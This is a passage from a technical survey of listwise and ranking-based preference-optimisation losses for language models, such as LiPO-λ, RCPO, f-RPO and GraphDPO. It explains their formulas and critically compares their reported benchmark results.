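| Pairwise logistic | $-\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\log\sigma(g_i-g_j)$ | DPO on all pairs |
| List likelihood | Plackett–Luce negative log-likelihood | PL-DPO |

SLiC differs from DPO mainly in that it stops pushing two responses apart once the better one's score is higher by 1. NCE turns the labels into a probability distribution over the list and fits the scores to it.

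The squared-error and sigmoid losses are pointwise, so they fit each score to its own label without comparing responses. With squared error, no policy can reach the targets when the responses come from the reference policy, because the scores average $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never above zero, while the labels average 0.5. Sigmoid cross-entropy has a milder version of this problem, since a label of 0.5 corresponds to a score of zero.

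### The lambda weight

The method that Liu and colleagues recommend, LiPO-λ, keeps DPO's logistic loss on every pair but multiplies it by a weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\psi_i>\psi_j}\Delta_{ij}\,\log\sigma(g_i-g_j)\Big], \qquad \Delta_{ij} = |G_i-G_j|\cdot\left|\frac{1}{D(q_i)}-\frac{1}{D(q_j)}\right|.$$

The gain $G_i = 2^{\psi_i}-1$ converts a label into a value. The position $q_i$ is where response $i$ lands when one sorts the list by the model's current scores, and $D(q) = \log_2(1+q)$ is the rank discount. (Another base for the logarithm would only rescale all the weights.)

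The weight comes from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search quality:

$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{G_i}{D(q_i)}.$$

A response in first place contributes its full gain, one in second place 63% of it, and one in eighth place 32%. If responses $i$ and $j$ trade places and the others stay where they are, DCG changes by $\Delta_{ij}$. DCG is a poor training loss because it changes only when the order of the responses changes, so its gradient with respect to the scores is zero almost everywhere. In 2006, Burges and colleagues addressed this problem for web search by using a smooth pairwise loss and weighting each pair by the size of the change in DCG when its two members trade places. The LambdaLoss framework provided a theoretical justification for this method in 2018.

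Suppose responses A, B and C have labels 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the model ranks B first, A second and C third. The gains are 0.866, 0.414 and 0.072. The table shows the weight of each pair under this ranking and after the model moves A to the top.

| Pair | Difference in gain | Weight when the model ranks B, A, C | Weight when the model ranks A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.452 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
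| A over C | 0.794 | 0.104 | 0.397 |
| B over C | 0.342 | 0.171 | 0.045 |

DCG under the first ranking is 0.996. Swapping A and B raises it to 1.163, the best possible value, and the difference of 0.167 is the weight of that pair. The pair A over C has the largest difference in gain, but at first it has the smallest weight because second and third place have similar discounts. Once A is in first place, swapping it with C would lower DCG far more, so the pair's weight almost quadruples. The formula is a sum over pairs, but each pair's weight depends on where the model puts every response in the list. At the start of training all scores are zero, so the first weights depend on how the software breaks ties.

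Under the first ranking, the heaviest pair is B over C, which the model already orders correctly. The gradient of the logistic loss offsets this because it includes a factor, $\sigma(g_j-g_i)$, that is larger for pairs in the wrong order. With scores of 1 for B, 0.5 for A and 0 for C, multiplying each pair's weight by this factor gives 0.104 for A over B, 0.039 for A over C and 0.046 for B over C. The misordered pair, A over B, gets 55% of the total, compared with 49% under plain DPO.

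The gain also brings back information about how much the responses' labels differ. Liu and colleagues compare a list labelled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 with a near-tie labelled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. If the model ranks both lists correctly, LiPO-λ weights the pair formed by the top two responses about 58 times more heavily in the first list than in the near-tie. The loss leaves out pairs with equal labels but still compares each tied response with responses that have different labels, so ties don't need to be broken at random.

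The analogy with search is imperfect. The discount describes a person who gradually loses interest while reading down a page of results, but a chatbot's user normally sees one response. A search engine also sorts documents that already exist, whereas a language model has to write a good response, so learning to order eight old samples better helps only if it improves the new text the model writes. The case for using DCG here therefore has to be mostly empirical.

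### The LiPO experiments

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a 770-million-parameter model from Google's 2019 T5 family, on Reddit TL;DR (forum posts with short summaries) and on the helpfulness part of AnthropicHH, the human comparisons that Song and colleagues used for PRO. They sampled eight responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and labelled them using an 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL reward model, which they had trained on human comparisons. All the losses used the same lists, with $\beta = 0.05$, and the pairwise losses used every pair.

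The table shows how often each trained policy's output beat the dataset's reference text, first according to the same reward model and then according to PaLM 2-L-IT, a separate language model. PaLM 2-L-IT judged each pair eight times, with the order flipped in four of those times.

| Loss | TL;DR, reward model | TL;DR, judge | AnthropicHH, reward model | AnthropicHH, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
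| Squared error | 49.43 | 39.94 | 57.55 | 21.97 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 64.14 | 49.28 | 71.35 | 25.72 |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 75.40 | 58.60 | 73.21 | 28.87 |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.23 | 67.16 | 89.68 | 42.07 |
| DPO on all pairs | 88.52 | 67.09 | 91.11 | 44.80 |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.27 | 67.13 | 90.61 | 43.25 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.60 | 68.26 | 92.60 | 47.90 |

The plain Plackett–Luce loss did no better than DPO on all pairs, and on AnthropicHH it did slightly worse. A listwise formula is evidently not enough by itself. Liu and colleagues blame the Plackett–Luce loss for enforcing a complete order without regard to the label values, but DPO on all pairs ignores the values too. A simpler explanation is that the two losses have similar gradients. For lists of eight, splitting a ranking into pairs should raise the variance of the estimate by about 13%, and even this assumes that the rankings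 are noisy draws from a Plackett–Luce model. Here a reward model sorted the responses, so there was little noise of that kind to average out. (The original table also labels the Plackett–Luce row "PRO", but the loss in it has neither PRO's reward scaling nor its supervised term.)

LiPO-λ came first in every column. According to the judge, it led DPO by 1.2 points on TL;DR and 3.1 on AnthropicHH. The 95% confidence intervals are about one point either way, so only the AnthropicHH lead is clear.

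The reward-model columns are less reliable. The T5-XXL model provided the training labels, determined which checkpoint of each run was kept, and served as a main metric. Yet it agreed with human preferences on only 73% of held-out summary pairs and 70% of dialogue pairs. On AnthropicHH it rated LiPO-λ's output above the reference text 93% of the time, while the judge did so 48% of the time. All the stronger policies show a similar gap, probably because they learned the reward model's biases along with its accurate preferences. Liu and colleagues added the judge for this reason.

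They also ran a human evaluation on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where three raters saw the outputs of three methods for each prompt and chose the best.

| Policy and task | DPO on all pairs | Plackett–Luce | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, TL;DR | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| T5-large, AnthropicHH | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| T5-XXL, TL;DR | 25% | 19% | 27% |

Raters had no preference in the remaining cases. The 40% is the paper's most impressive figure, but the lead over DPO shrank from 21 points to 2 when T5-XXL replaced T5-large as the policy. Leads with the larger policy were also small under the automatic judge, at 1.4 points on TL;DR and 1.0 on AnthropicHH. Policy size mattered far more than the loss. Moving from T5-large to T5-XXL raised DPO's win rate under the judge by 15 points on TL;DR and 24 on AnthropicHH.

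Liu and colleagues ran two ablations to find where LiPO-λ's advantage comes from. In the first, they varied the length of the lists on TL;DR. Most losses did better with more than two responses, but only LiPO-λ kept improving steadily as the lists grew. Longer lists require more computation, because the reward model compares every pair and the number of pairs grows with the square of $K$. In the second ablation, they replaced the difference in gain, the difference in discount, or both with a constant. The full weight worked best on both datasets.

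In the last experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the reward model's labels with human rankings, using the 2,600 OpenAssistant training prompts that had exactly three ranked replies. Their formula always gives such a list the labels 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17, so the gain doesn't reflect how close the replies are, and any benefit must come from emphasising the top of the list. LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons with the reference text, DPO 25.5% and Plackett–Luce 23.5%. The validation set had only 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO is two or three prompts.

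### Losses that approximate the metric itself

LiPO-λ keeps a pairwise loss and uses DCG only to weight the pairs. Later methods replace the sorting step with a smooth approximation and train on the metric more directly. They use normalised DCG (NDCG), which divides DCG by its best possible value, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The ranking B, A, C in the example scores 0.857.

*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (OPO; Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) uses a soft sort, which spreads each response over all places according to the scores instead of assigning it to one. With the scores from the example and a smoothing parameter of 1, first place goes 57% to B, 35% to A and 8% to C. The shares for each place sum to one, but a response's shares across all places may not. Here they sum to 1.15 for A and 0.93 each for B and C, so A's gain counts for too much. OPO therefore rescales the matrix of shares until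 each response's shares also sum to one (Sinkhorn scaling). The loss is the negative of the resulting NDCG. A Qwen2 model with 0.5 billion parameters won 64.3% of comparisons with its starting point when trained with the rescaling, and 57.3% without it.

Zhao and colleagues built their training data by combining UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt with five from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model and keeping eight of the nine. On Mistral-7B, OPO's average win rate was 80.85%, compared with 80.71% for DPO with LiPO's weights, 78.25% for DPO on all pairs, and 67.38% for DPO on just the best and worst responses. Training DPO on all pairs instead of one therefore raised the average by about 11 points, while the losses that used more of the list differed by at most about 3.

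*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments*, the version published in 2025, renames the method PPA and adds a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training. The judges are a reward model that compares pairs, the scoring model that also produced the training labels, and GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

| Loss | Pair-comparing model | Scoring model | AlpacaEval |
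|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 72.96 | 74.39 | 59.64 |
| Plackett–Luce | 72.46 | 74.77 | 59.83 |
| DPO with LiPO's weights | 71.80 | 72.74 | 60.38 |
| PPA | 74.34 | 75.58 | 61.32 |

PPA leads by one to two points, while LiPO's weights do worse than plain DPO on two of the three measures. The advantage that LiPO-λ had on T5 clearly does not hold in every setting. The Plackett–Luce loss and DPO on all pairs are again almost level. In a human evaluation, 20 raters preferred PPA to LiPO in 54% of cases and to DPO in 55%. With only 300 pairs spread over three match-ups, neither figure is strong evidence of a preference for PPA.

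Other results make it doubtful that NDCG itself is responsible for the improvement. A smaller smoothing parameter brings the soft sort closer to real sorting, but win rates fell as the approximation improved. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the true metric changes in steps, with no gradient between them, and that forcing a strict order on several good responses can lower the probability of some of them. Replacing the exponential gain with the raw label lowered win rates by less than a point. A small difference is expected, because the gain $2^{\psi}-1$ is nearly linear for labels between 0 and 1. In web search, where grades often run from 0 to 4, the same formula makes a grade of 4 worth 15 times as much as a grade of 1.

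*Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and Yu, 2024) introduces DRPO, which trains with a loss called diffNDCG. The loss sorts responses using a network of comparisons between neighbours. The network blends each pair in proportions that depend on their scores, whereas an ordinary sort would either swap them or leave them in place. The rows and columns of the resulting soft permutation matrix sum to one by construction, so it needs no rescaling. DRPO also drops the reference policy. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token plus an adjustment that favours lower-ranked responses, so a better response must outscore a worse one by a margin that grows with the distance between their ranks.

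On AnthropicHH with lists of eight, GPT-4 preferred DRPO's output to the dataset's chosen response 42.8% of the time for Qwen1.5-0.5B and 69.1% for the 1.8-billion-parameter version, compared with 35.6% and 63.0% for LiPO. The new score accounts for much of DRPO's lead. When Zhou and colleagues put the usual implicit score back, the smaller model's win rate fell to 38.3%. The remaining lead of 2.7 points over LiPO is smaller than the spread reported for either figure (3.35 points for DRPO without the new score and 4.28 for LiPO). Giving the new score to PiRank, an older ranking loss from the search literature, raised its win rate from 26.1% to 42.4%, almost the same as DRPO's. Four discount functions, from $1/\sqrt{q}$ to $1/q^2$, all gave win rates between 40% and 43%.

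Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback reached a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 26.5% with DRPO, 25.3% with LiPO and 15.1% with DPO on single pairs. As in the OPO experiments, using the whole list brought a large gain and refining the loss added a small one. Zhou and colleagues defend NDCG as a target by showing that it rises with the win rate during training. Almost any measure of progress would do so in a successful run, so this is weak evidence that NDCG causes the improvement.

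### Top-heavy rankings and mixed criteria

A simpler way to favour the top of a list is to stop reading the ranking partway down. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *K-order Ranking Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, keep the first $m$ factors of the Plackett–Luce likelihood and drop the rest:

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_m \succ \text{all others} \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{m}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

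With $m=1$ the loss only compares the best item with the others, and with $m=K-1$ it uses the full ranking. It uses neither gains nor discounts. Cai and colleagues designed it for product search and recommendation, where users look at only a few results and the order further down is often unreliable. They choose $m$ separately for each query by counting the items that the model rates above a threshold, and train on small values of $m$ before larger ones. They report better rankings than with full-order training, from fewer samples and with less sensitivity to noise in the model's ratings. In these tasks the model sorts a given list, so the results may not carry over to open-ended writing.

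In *Multi-Preference Lambda-weighted Listwise DPO for Dynamic Preference Alignment* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), λ is a set of weights on criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and is unrelated to DCG despite the similar name. Each criterion has its own preference distribution over the list. The method mixes these distributions in the proportions λ and fits the policy to the mixture with softmax cross-entropy. Sun and colleagues draw λ at random during training so that users can later choose their own mixture without retraining, and they report results on a par with DPO when the criteria stay fixed. But the policy in their loss does not receive λ as an input, and the loss is linear in the mixture, so averaging over uniformly random λ is the same as training on equal weights. For λ to have any effect after training, the model would have to receive it, for instance as part of the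 prompt.

### Comparisons on newer models

Researchers still use LiPO's weights. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) adopts them for cross-lingual training because DPO's single pair can't represent a ranking of several responses, and it treats the weight as a stronger penalty for moving a good response far from its proper place. Few studies directly test the weights against other losses on recent models. The broadest recent comparison of ranked losses, *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026), covers Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with up to 8 billion parameters but leaves out LiPO-λ. Its ranked baselines are the Plackett–Luce loss and RCPO, a method based on other models of how people choose.

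## Other ways to model a ranking: choice models, divergences and graphs

The losses described so far either use the Plackett–Luce likelihood or sum weighted pairwise terms. Economists and marketing researchers have long modelled how people choose from a set of products, and many of their models can replace Plackett–Luce in the DPO derivation. Other methods change the quantity that training estimates, or replace the ranked list with a graph that leaves some responses unordered.

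### Turning a choice model into a loss

Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, introduced Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), a general method for building losses from choice models. A choice model gives the probability that a judge who sees a list of responses picks a particular one, or ranks a particular few at the top in a particular order. RCPO works with any choice model whose probabilities depend on the prompt and the responses only through the rewards, and whose log-likelihood has a usable gradient. It replaces the reward with the implicit score and maximises the likelihood. DPO is the special case with two responses and the Bradley–Terry model.

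The best-known choice model is the multinomial logit (MNL), which dates from 1972. Each response has a utility equal to its reward plus random noise, and the judge picks the response with the highest utility. With noise from a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are a softmax over the rewards. If the judge picks $y_w$ from a list of $K$ and says nothing about the others, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MNL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{g(x,y_w)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{g(x,y_i)}}\right].$$

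In top-k feedback, the judge orders the best $m$ responses and leaves the rest unordered. The MNL loss then keeps only the first $m$ stages of the Plackett–Luce loss. Cai and colleagues use the same truncated loss for recommendation. For responses A, B and C with scores 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.408 for the label "A is best" and 0.721 for the full ranking A, B, C.

### Mallows-RMJ, a model that uses only the order

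In a Mallows model, the probability of a ranking at distance $d$ from the central ranking is proportional to $\phi^d$, where the dispersion $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. A low $\phi$ means that judges nearly always reproduce the central ranking. To find the probability that a judge picks a given response, one normally has to sum over every ranking that places it above the rest of the list, which is impractical when there are many items. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, found a distance, the reverse major index (RMJ), for which this sum has a simple form:

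$$P(y_i \mid \text{list}) = \frac{\phi^{d_i}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{K-1}},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of responses in the list that the central ranking places above $y_i$.

With $\phi = 0.5$, a judge picks the best of three responses 57% of the time, the second 29% and the third 14%. In a list of two, the judge picks the better response 67% of the time. These figures are the same whether the best response is slightly better than the second or far better. Unlike under Plackett–Luce, the odds between two responses also depend on what else is in the list. The judge picks the best response four times as often as the third when the second is present, but only twice as often when it is absent.

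Taking the negative logarithm turns this into a loss. The denominator doesn't depend on the policy, so what remains is $-\log\phi(x)$ times the number of responses that the policy scores above the judge's choice. A count changes in steps and has no useful gradient, so Tang and Feng replace each step with a sigmoid. The single-best loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMJ}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\phi(x)\sum_{i\neq w}\sigma\big(g(x,y_i)-g(x,y_w)\big)\Big],$$

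and the top-k loss, with $g_i = g(x,y_i)$, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMJ},m} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\phi(x)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}(K-i)\,\sigma(g_{i+1}-g_i) + \sum_{j=m+1}^{K}\sigma(g_j-g_m)\Big)\Big].$$

The factor $K-i$ puts more weight on the top of the list. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and we leave out the factor $-\log\phi(x)$, the loss is 1.58 for the ranking B, A, C and 0.97 for A, C, B. Under Plackett–Luce, A, C, B has the higher loss, at 1.72 compared with 1.53 for B, A, C.

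The simple formula has a drawback, because the RMJ distance compares only neighbours within the ranked part. Suppose the central ranking is A, B, C and $\phi = 0.5$. The model predicts that a judge who puts B first will then put C ahead of A two times out of three, although A is the best response. Few real judges would do this. It probably matters little when a reward model sorts the list, but it is a reason for caution with noisy human rankings.

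The sigmoids also make the trained loss depend on the size of the score gaps, not only on the order. Tang and Feng suggest that ignoring the size of rewards makes the model robust to noisy feedback. In the smoothed version, the gradient is a more likely source of robustness. It weights each comparison by $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, where $z$ is the score gap, and this weight peaks at 0.25 when the two scores are equal. If the preferred response trails by 5, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.99 and the RMJ loss gives it 0.007. A wrong label therefore can't change the policy much, but the loss also barely corrects the policy when it is confidently wrong.

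Nobody observes the dispersion, so Tang and Feng adapt a proxy from MallowsPO, an earlier pairwise method. They compute the entropy of the model's next-token distributions along each response in the list, average over the responses, and divide by the largest possible value. They use the negative logarithm of this ratio in place of $-\log\phi(x)$. A prompt with 10% of the maximum entropy gets a weight of 2.30, and one with 50% gets 0.69. The proxy needs no extra training, but it measures how predictable the model's wording is, which may differ from how much people agree about the answers. For example, the model's answers to a contested political question can have very predictable wording.

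### RCPO's results

Tang and Feng sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model they were about to train, and ranked them with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Ordinary DPO and the other pairwise methods used only the best and worst of the five. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 (805 general instructions), Arena-Hard (500 technical prompts) and held-out UltraFeedback prompts. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges favouring longer answers. The table gives win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference policy.

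| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 42.5 |
| DPO, best and worst | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 62.4 |
| SimPO | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| DPO, all pairs from the top two | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | 52.0 |
| MNL, single best | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 64.6 |
| MNL, top two | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 | 64.0 |
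| Mallows-RMJ, best and worst | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 66.3 |
| Mallows-RMJ, single best | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 | 67.6 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 68.9 |

Mallows-RMJ with the top two responses leads on three of the four measures. Most of its 13-point lead over DPO in raw win rate comes from the loss function rather than the longer list. Trained on the same best-and-worst pairs as DPO, Mallows-RMJ scores 8.5 points higher, and the top-two ranking adds another 4.3. For MNL, ranking the top two responses brought no clear benefit over identifying only the best.

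The length-controlled win rates are less favourable to RCPO. SimPO beats the best RCPO variant by 2.2 points, and DPO trails that variant by only 0.7. Mallows-RMJ's raw win rate is 11 points higher than its length-controlled rate, while DPO's two rates are about equal, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain. Tang and Feng count DPO and SimPO as special cases of RCPO, so they measure their headline lead of 4 points against IPO, a weaker pairwise method.

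The results on the other two models were also mixed. With Gemma-2-9B, Mallows-RMJ had a higher raw win rate than DPO (59.8% against 56.1%) but a lower length-controlled one (55.6% against 58.0%). With Mistral-7B, it led on both AlpacaEval measures, with a length-controlled win rate of 29.6% against 26.3% for SimPO and 23.3% for DPO, but scored below SimPO on Arena-Hard (16.9% against 19.3%). The results also depended on the judge. When GPT-5-mini judged the Llama models on Arena-Hard, the top-two version scored 25.8%, about level with DPO (25.9%) and below SimPO (27.2%).

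### How much of the ranking to use

To test how much of a ranking is useful for training, Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B on the same five responses but varied how many of the top places were ordered. Ordering the top four gives the full ranking, since the remaining response must be fifth.

| Responses ordered, out of five | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
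| 1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 37.7 |
| 4 | 39.9 | 51.1 | 37.4 |

A depth of two works best on AlpacaEval and a depth of three on Arena-Hard. The differences in raw win rate are about the size of its standard error, 1.7 points, so they are too small to tell which of the two depths is better. But the full ranking scores 2 points lower on the length-controlled measure, which has a standard error of about 0.3. Tang and Feng suggest that the order of the weaker responses is harder to judge and adds noise. In lists of three, using the full order did slightly worse than using only the best response on AlpacaEval and slightly better on Arena-Hard. Song and colleagues also found little value in ordering the lower responses when they tested PRO.

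When feedback identified only the best response, lengthening the list from two responses to five raised the raw win rate from 48.7% to 51.2% but barely changed the other two measures. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list and hardly depends on how many of its responses are ranked. With the top-two loss, about 40% of the data was enough to match DPO trained on all of it.

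Haldar and colleagues report that longer rankings keep improving results, but their data and their measure both favour this finding. They kept only lists in which the reward model scored neighbouring responses at least 0.5 points apart, which removed about 41% of the complete lists. They also measured how well the trained policy reproduced the order of five given responses, which depends partly on the lower ranks. Their finding is compatible with Tang and Feng's if lower ranks help only when they are reliable.

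### Why training on all pairs helped in one study and hurt in another

In Tang and Feng's experiments, DPO on many pairs did worse on every measure than DPO on one pair, and took 11.5 hours instead of 1.5. In Liu and colleagues' LiPO experiments, however, DPO improved when they used every pair in a list instead of one.

The two comparisons use different baselines. Liu and colleagues compared all pairs with a single sampled pair, which is often a near-tie, while Tang and Feng used the pair with the widest gap. This can't fully explain the different results, because Zhao and colleagues also used the best and worst responses as their single pair and found that using all pairs did about 11 points better.

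A more likely cause is overtraining. A top-two ranking of five responses implies seven pairs, and Tang and Feng trained on these pairs as an enlarged dataset, which fits the roughly sevenfold increase in training time. The policy therefore sees the same few responses repeatedly in one pass. OpenAI's first InstructGPT reward model overfitted in this way until OpenAI kept each list's pairs in one batch. Liu and colleagues put all the pairs from a list into one loss. They also kept the checkpoint that scored best with their reward model, which guards against overtraining.

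A comparison by Haldar and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained with DPO on pairs and with the Plackett–Luce loss on lists of five, using the same number of updates for both. DPO used ten pairs for each list, which is the number of pairs a list of five contains. On Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the policy's ranking and the target ranking was 0.439 before training, 0.448 after DPO and 0.453 after Plackett–Luce, so DPO was slightly behind but did not collapse.

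Other differences may also have contributed. LiPO used small T5 models, fine-tuned only on example answers, and scored the results partly with the reward model that had labelled the data. Tang and Feng started from chat models already tuned on preferences, and the five samples from these models may be closer to each other in quality. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

### Contrasting the top and bottom of the list

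Haldar and colleagues' own method, ranked f-divergence preference optimisation (f-RPO), treats training as measuring the difference between two distributions rather than modelling a judge's choices. One distribution is made up mostly of high-ranked responses and the other mostly of low-ranked ones. An f-divergence measures such a difference by averaging a convex function $f$ of the ratio of the two probabilities. KL and total variation are examples.

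Every f-divergence equals the highest value that a certain expression can reach when one searches over all scoring functions. The expression rewards high scores on the first distribution and penalises them on the second. f-RPO uses the policy's implicit score as the scoring function, so maximising the expression trains the policy. With $h$ for an increasing function that keeps scores in the allowed range, and $f^{*}$ for the convex conjugate of $f$, the loss is

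$$\mathcal{L}_{f} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} w_i\Big(h(g_i) - \sum_{j=i+1}^{K} q_{ij}\, f^{*}\big(h(g_j)\big)\Big)\right].$$

The weights $w_i$ are proportional to $K-i$, so the top ranks count most as good examples. The weights $q_{ij}$ are proportional to $j-i$, so responses far below rank $i$ count most as bad ones. Each set of weights sums to one. For a list of three, the total-variation and reverse-KL versions work out as

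$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac12\big[-0.667\,\sigma(g_1) - 0.111\,\sigma(g_2) + 0.778\,\sigma(g_3)\big],$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RKL}} = 0.667\,e^{-g_1} + 0.333\,e^{-g_2} + 0.222\,g_2 + 0.778\,g_3.$$

At the start of training, both push the first response up strongly, the second up slightly and the third down hard, in nearly the same proportions as Plackett–Luce. They differ from it later because they depend on each individual score, not only on the differences between scores. In the reverse-KL loss, the exponential term grows quickly if the best response falls below its reference probability. But the push on the worst response stays at 0.778 no matter how unlikely that response already is.

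Haldar and colleagues proved that, at the optimum with unlimited data, the scores never reverse the true order of quality. Scores can be equal, however, and the ideal total-variation solution has only two distinct scores, one for responses more typical of the top of the list and one for the rest. The proof also assumes that every ranking follows a single true measure of quality without error.

They trained base models, which had no instruction tuning, on 1,675 ranked lists of five. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the policy's ranking and the target ranking (1 is perfect agreement), and how often GPT-4.1-mini preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

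| Loss | Correlation, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correlation, Qwen2.5-7B | Win rate, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Win rate, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | −0.043 | 0.439 | – | – |
| Plackett–Luce | 0.047 | 0.453 | 56.5 | 48.6 |
| Mallows-RMJ | 0.039 | 0.467 | 58.8 | 50.8 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 0.129 | 0.486 | 81.2 | 55.3 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 0.154 | 0.483 | 70.1 | 51.2 |

The f-RPO losses lead clearly on the small model and modestly on the larger ones. The win rates can exaggerate the improvement, because the untrained models often refused harmless questions or repeated a word until they ran out of space. On Qwen2.5-7B, Plackett–Luce picked out the top response most accurately, at 30.5%, while the total-variation loss scored 28.4%, below the base model's 29.3%.

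The choice of divergence matters more than the general framework. Haldar and colleagues tried six divergences on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Reverse KL and total variation reached correlations of 0.165 and 0.149, above the 0.113 of Plackett–Luce, while the other four, including ordinary KL, fell between 0.093 and 0.105. All the methods used the same learning rate and $\beta$, so tuning each loss separately might change the order.

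### Preference graphs for ties and missing comparisons

All the methods above except the single-best and top-k losses need a strict order, which automatic checks often can't supply. If five of eight solutions to a maths problem are correct, there is no reason to rank one correct solution above another. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, replaced the list with a graph. Their method, GraphDPO, draws an arrow from response $i$ to response $j$ when $i$ is better, and no arrow when the two are tied or nobody can compare them. Let $N(i)$ be the set of responses that $i$ beats. The loss for one prompt is the average of

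$$\ell_i = -g_i + \log\Big(e^{g_i} + \sum_{j\in N(i)} e^{g_j}\Big)$$

over all responses that beat at least one other. Each term is an MNL choice in which response $i$ competes only with responses it beats. With two responses this is DPO, and with a strict order it is the Plackett–Luce loss divided by $K-1$.

In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model wrote eight programs for the same task. Two passed all the tests, three passed 60% and three passed none. This gives a graph with three layers and 21 arrows, one for each pair of programs with different results, and no arrows for the 7 tied pairs. When all scores are zero, each perfect program is compared with six others and has a loss of $\log 7 = 1.95$. Each program that passed 60% is compared with three others and has a loss of $\log 4 = 1.39$. The average over these five programs is 1.61. A Plackett–Luce loss would have to put one of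 the perfect programs first and push the other's score down.

Liu and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on eight fresh responses per prompt and tested them on GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition problems) and APPS (programming). They label their strict-ranking baseline PRO, but it lacks the reward scaling of Song and colleagues' method. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with its group's average. *Follow the Winners* derives GRPO from a bound on the single-best choice model.

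| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| DPO, best and worst | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| Strict ranking | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| LiPO-λ | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with a verified solution added | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

GraphDPO scores highest in every comparison, and the gaps are larger than the variation between runs. Answers on GSM8K and MATH-500 are either right or wrong, so the graph has only two layers and the gain can't come from a richer ranking. A test with two responses per prompt suggests that the gain comes from how GraphDPO handles ties. GraphDPO and the strict-ranking loss are the same formula when one response is right and the other wrong, but when both are right or both are wrong, GraphDPO skips the pair while the strict-ranking loss trains on an arbitrary order. In this test, GraphDPO scored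 88.8% on GSM8K and strict ranking scored 86.7%. The model started at 81% accuracy, so at least two thirds of its early pairs would be ties. SWEPO, which contrasts groups of good and bad responses without ordering the responses within each group, reached 91.3%, much closer to GraphDPO.

The evidence that deeper graphs help is weaker. On APPS, GraphDPO's improvement over the untrained model was 16.8 points on prompts with two layers, 25.9 with three and 36.2 with four or more. The last group has only 13 prompts, and the first seems to include prompts on which all eight programs tied, such as those the model had already solved. Because the comparison is with the untrained model and not with a strict ranking, it mainly shows that training helps most where the model's results vary.

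### Matching the loss to the feedback

When a user picks one draft out of several, a single-best loss can use that choice without assuming an order for the rest. MNL is the natural choice if preferences vary in strength and the labels are fairly clean. Mallows-RMJ is worth trying if wrong labels are common, as long as one checks the length of the resulting answers.

A top-k loss suits annotators who can name the best two or three answers but would have to guess at the order of the rest. It also works on a full ranking whose lower part is unreliable, since the trainer can cut the ranking at any depth. A full-order loss, whether Plackett–Luce or f-RPO, makes sense when the gaps between neighbouring answers are clear throughout the ranking, as in Haldar and colleagues' filtered lists. A reward model or an automatic check supplied the order in all three sets of experiments, so the best depth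 for human rankings is still unknown.

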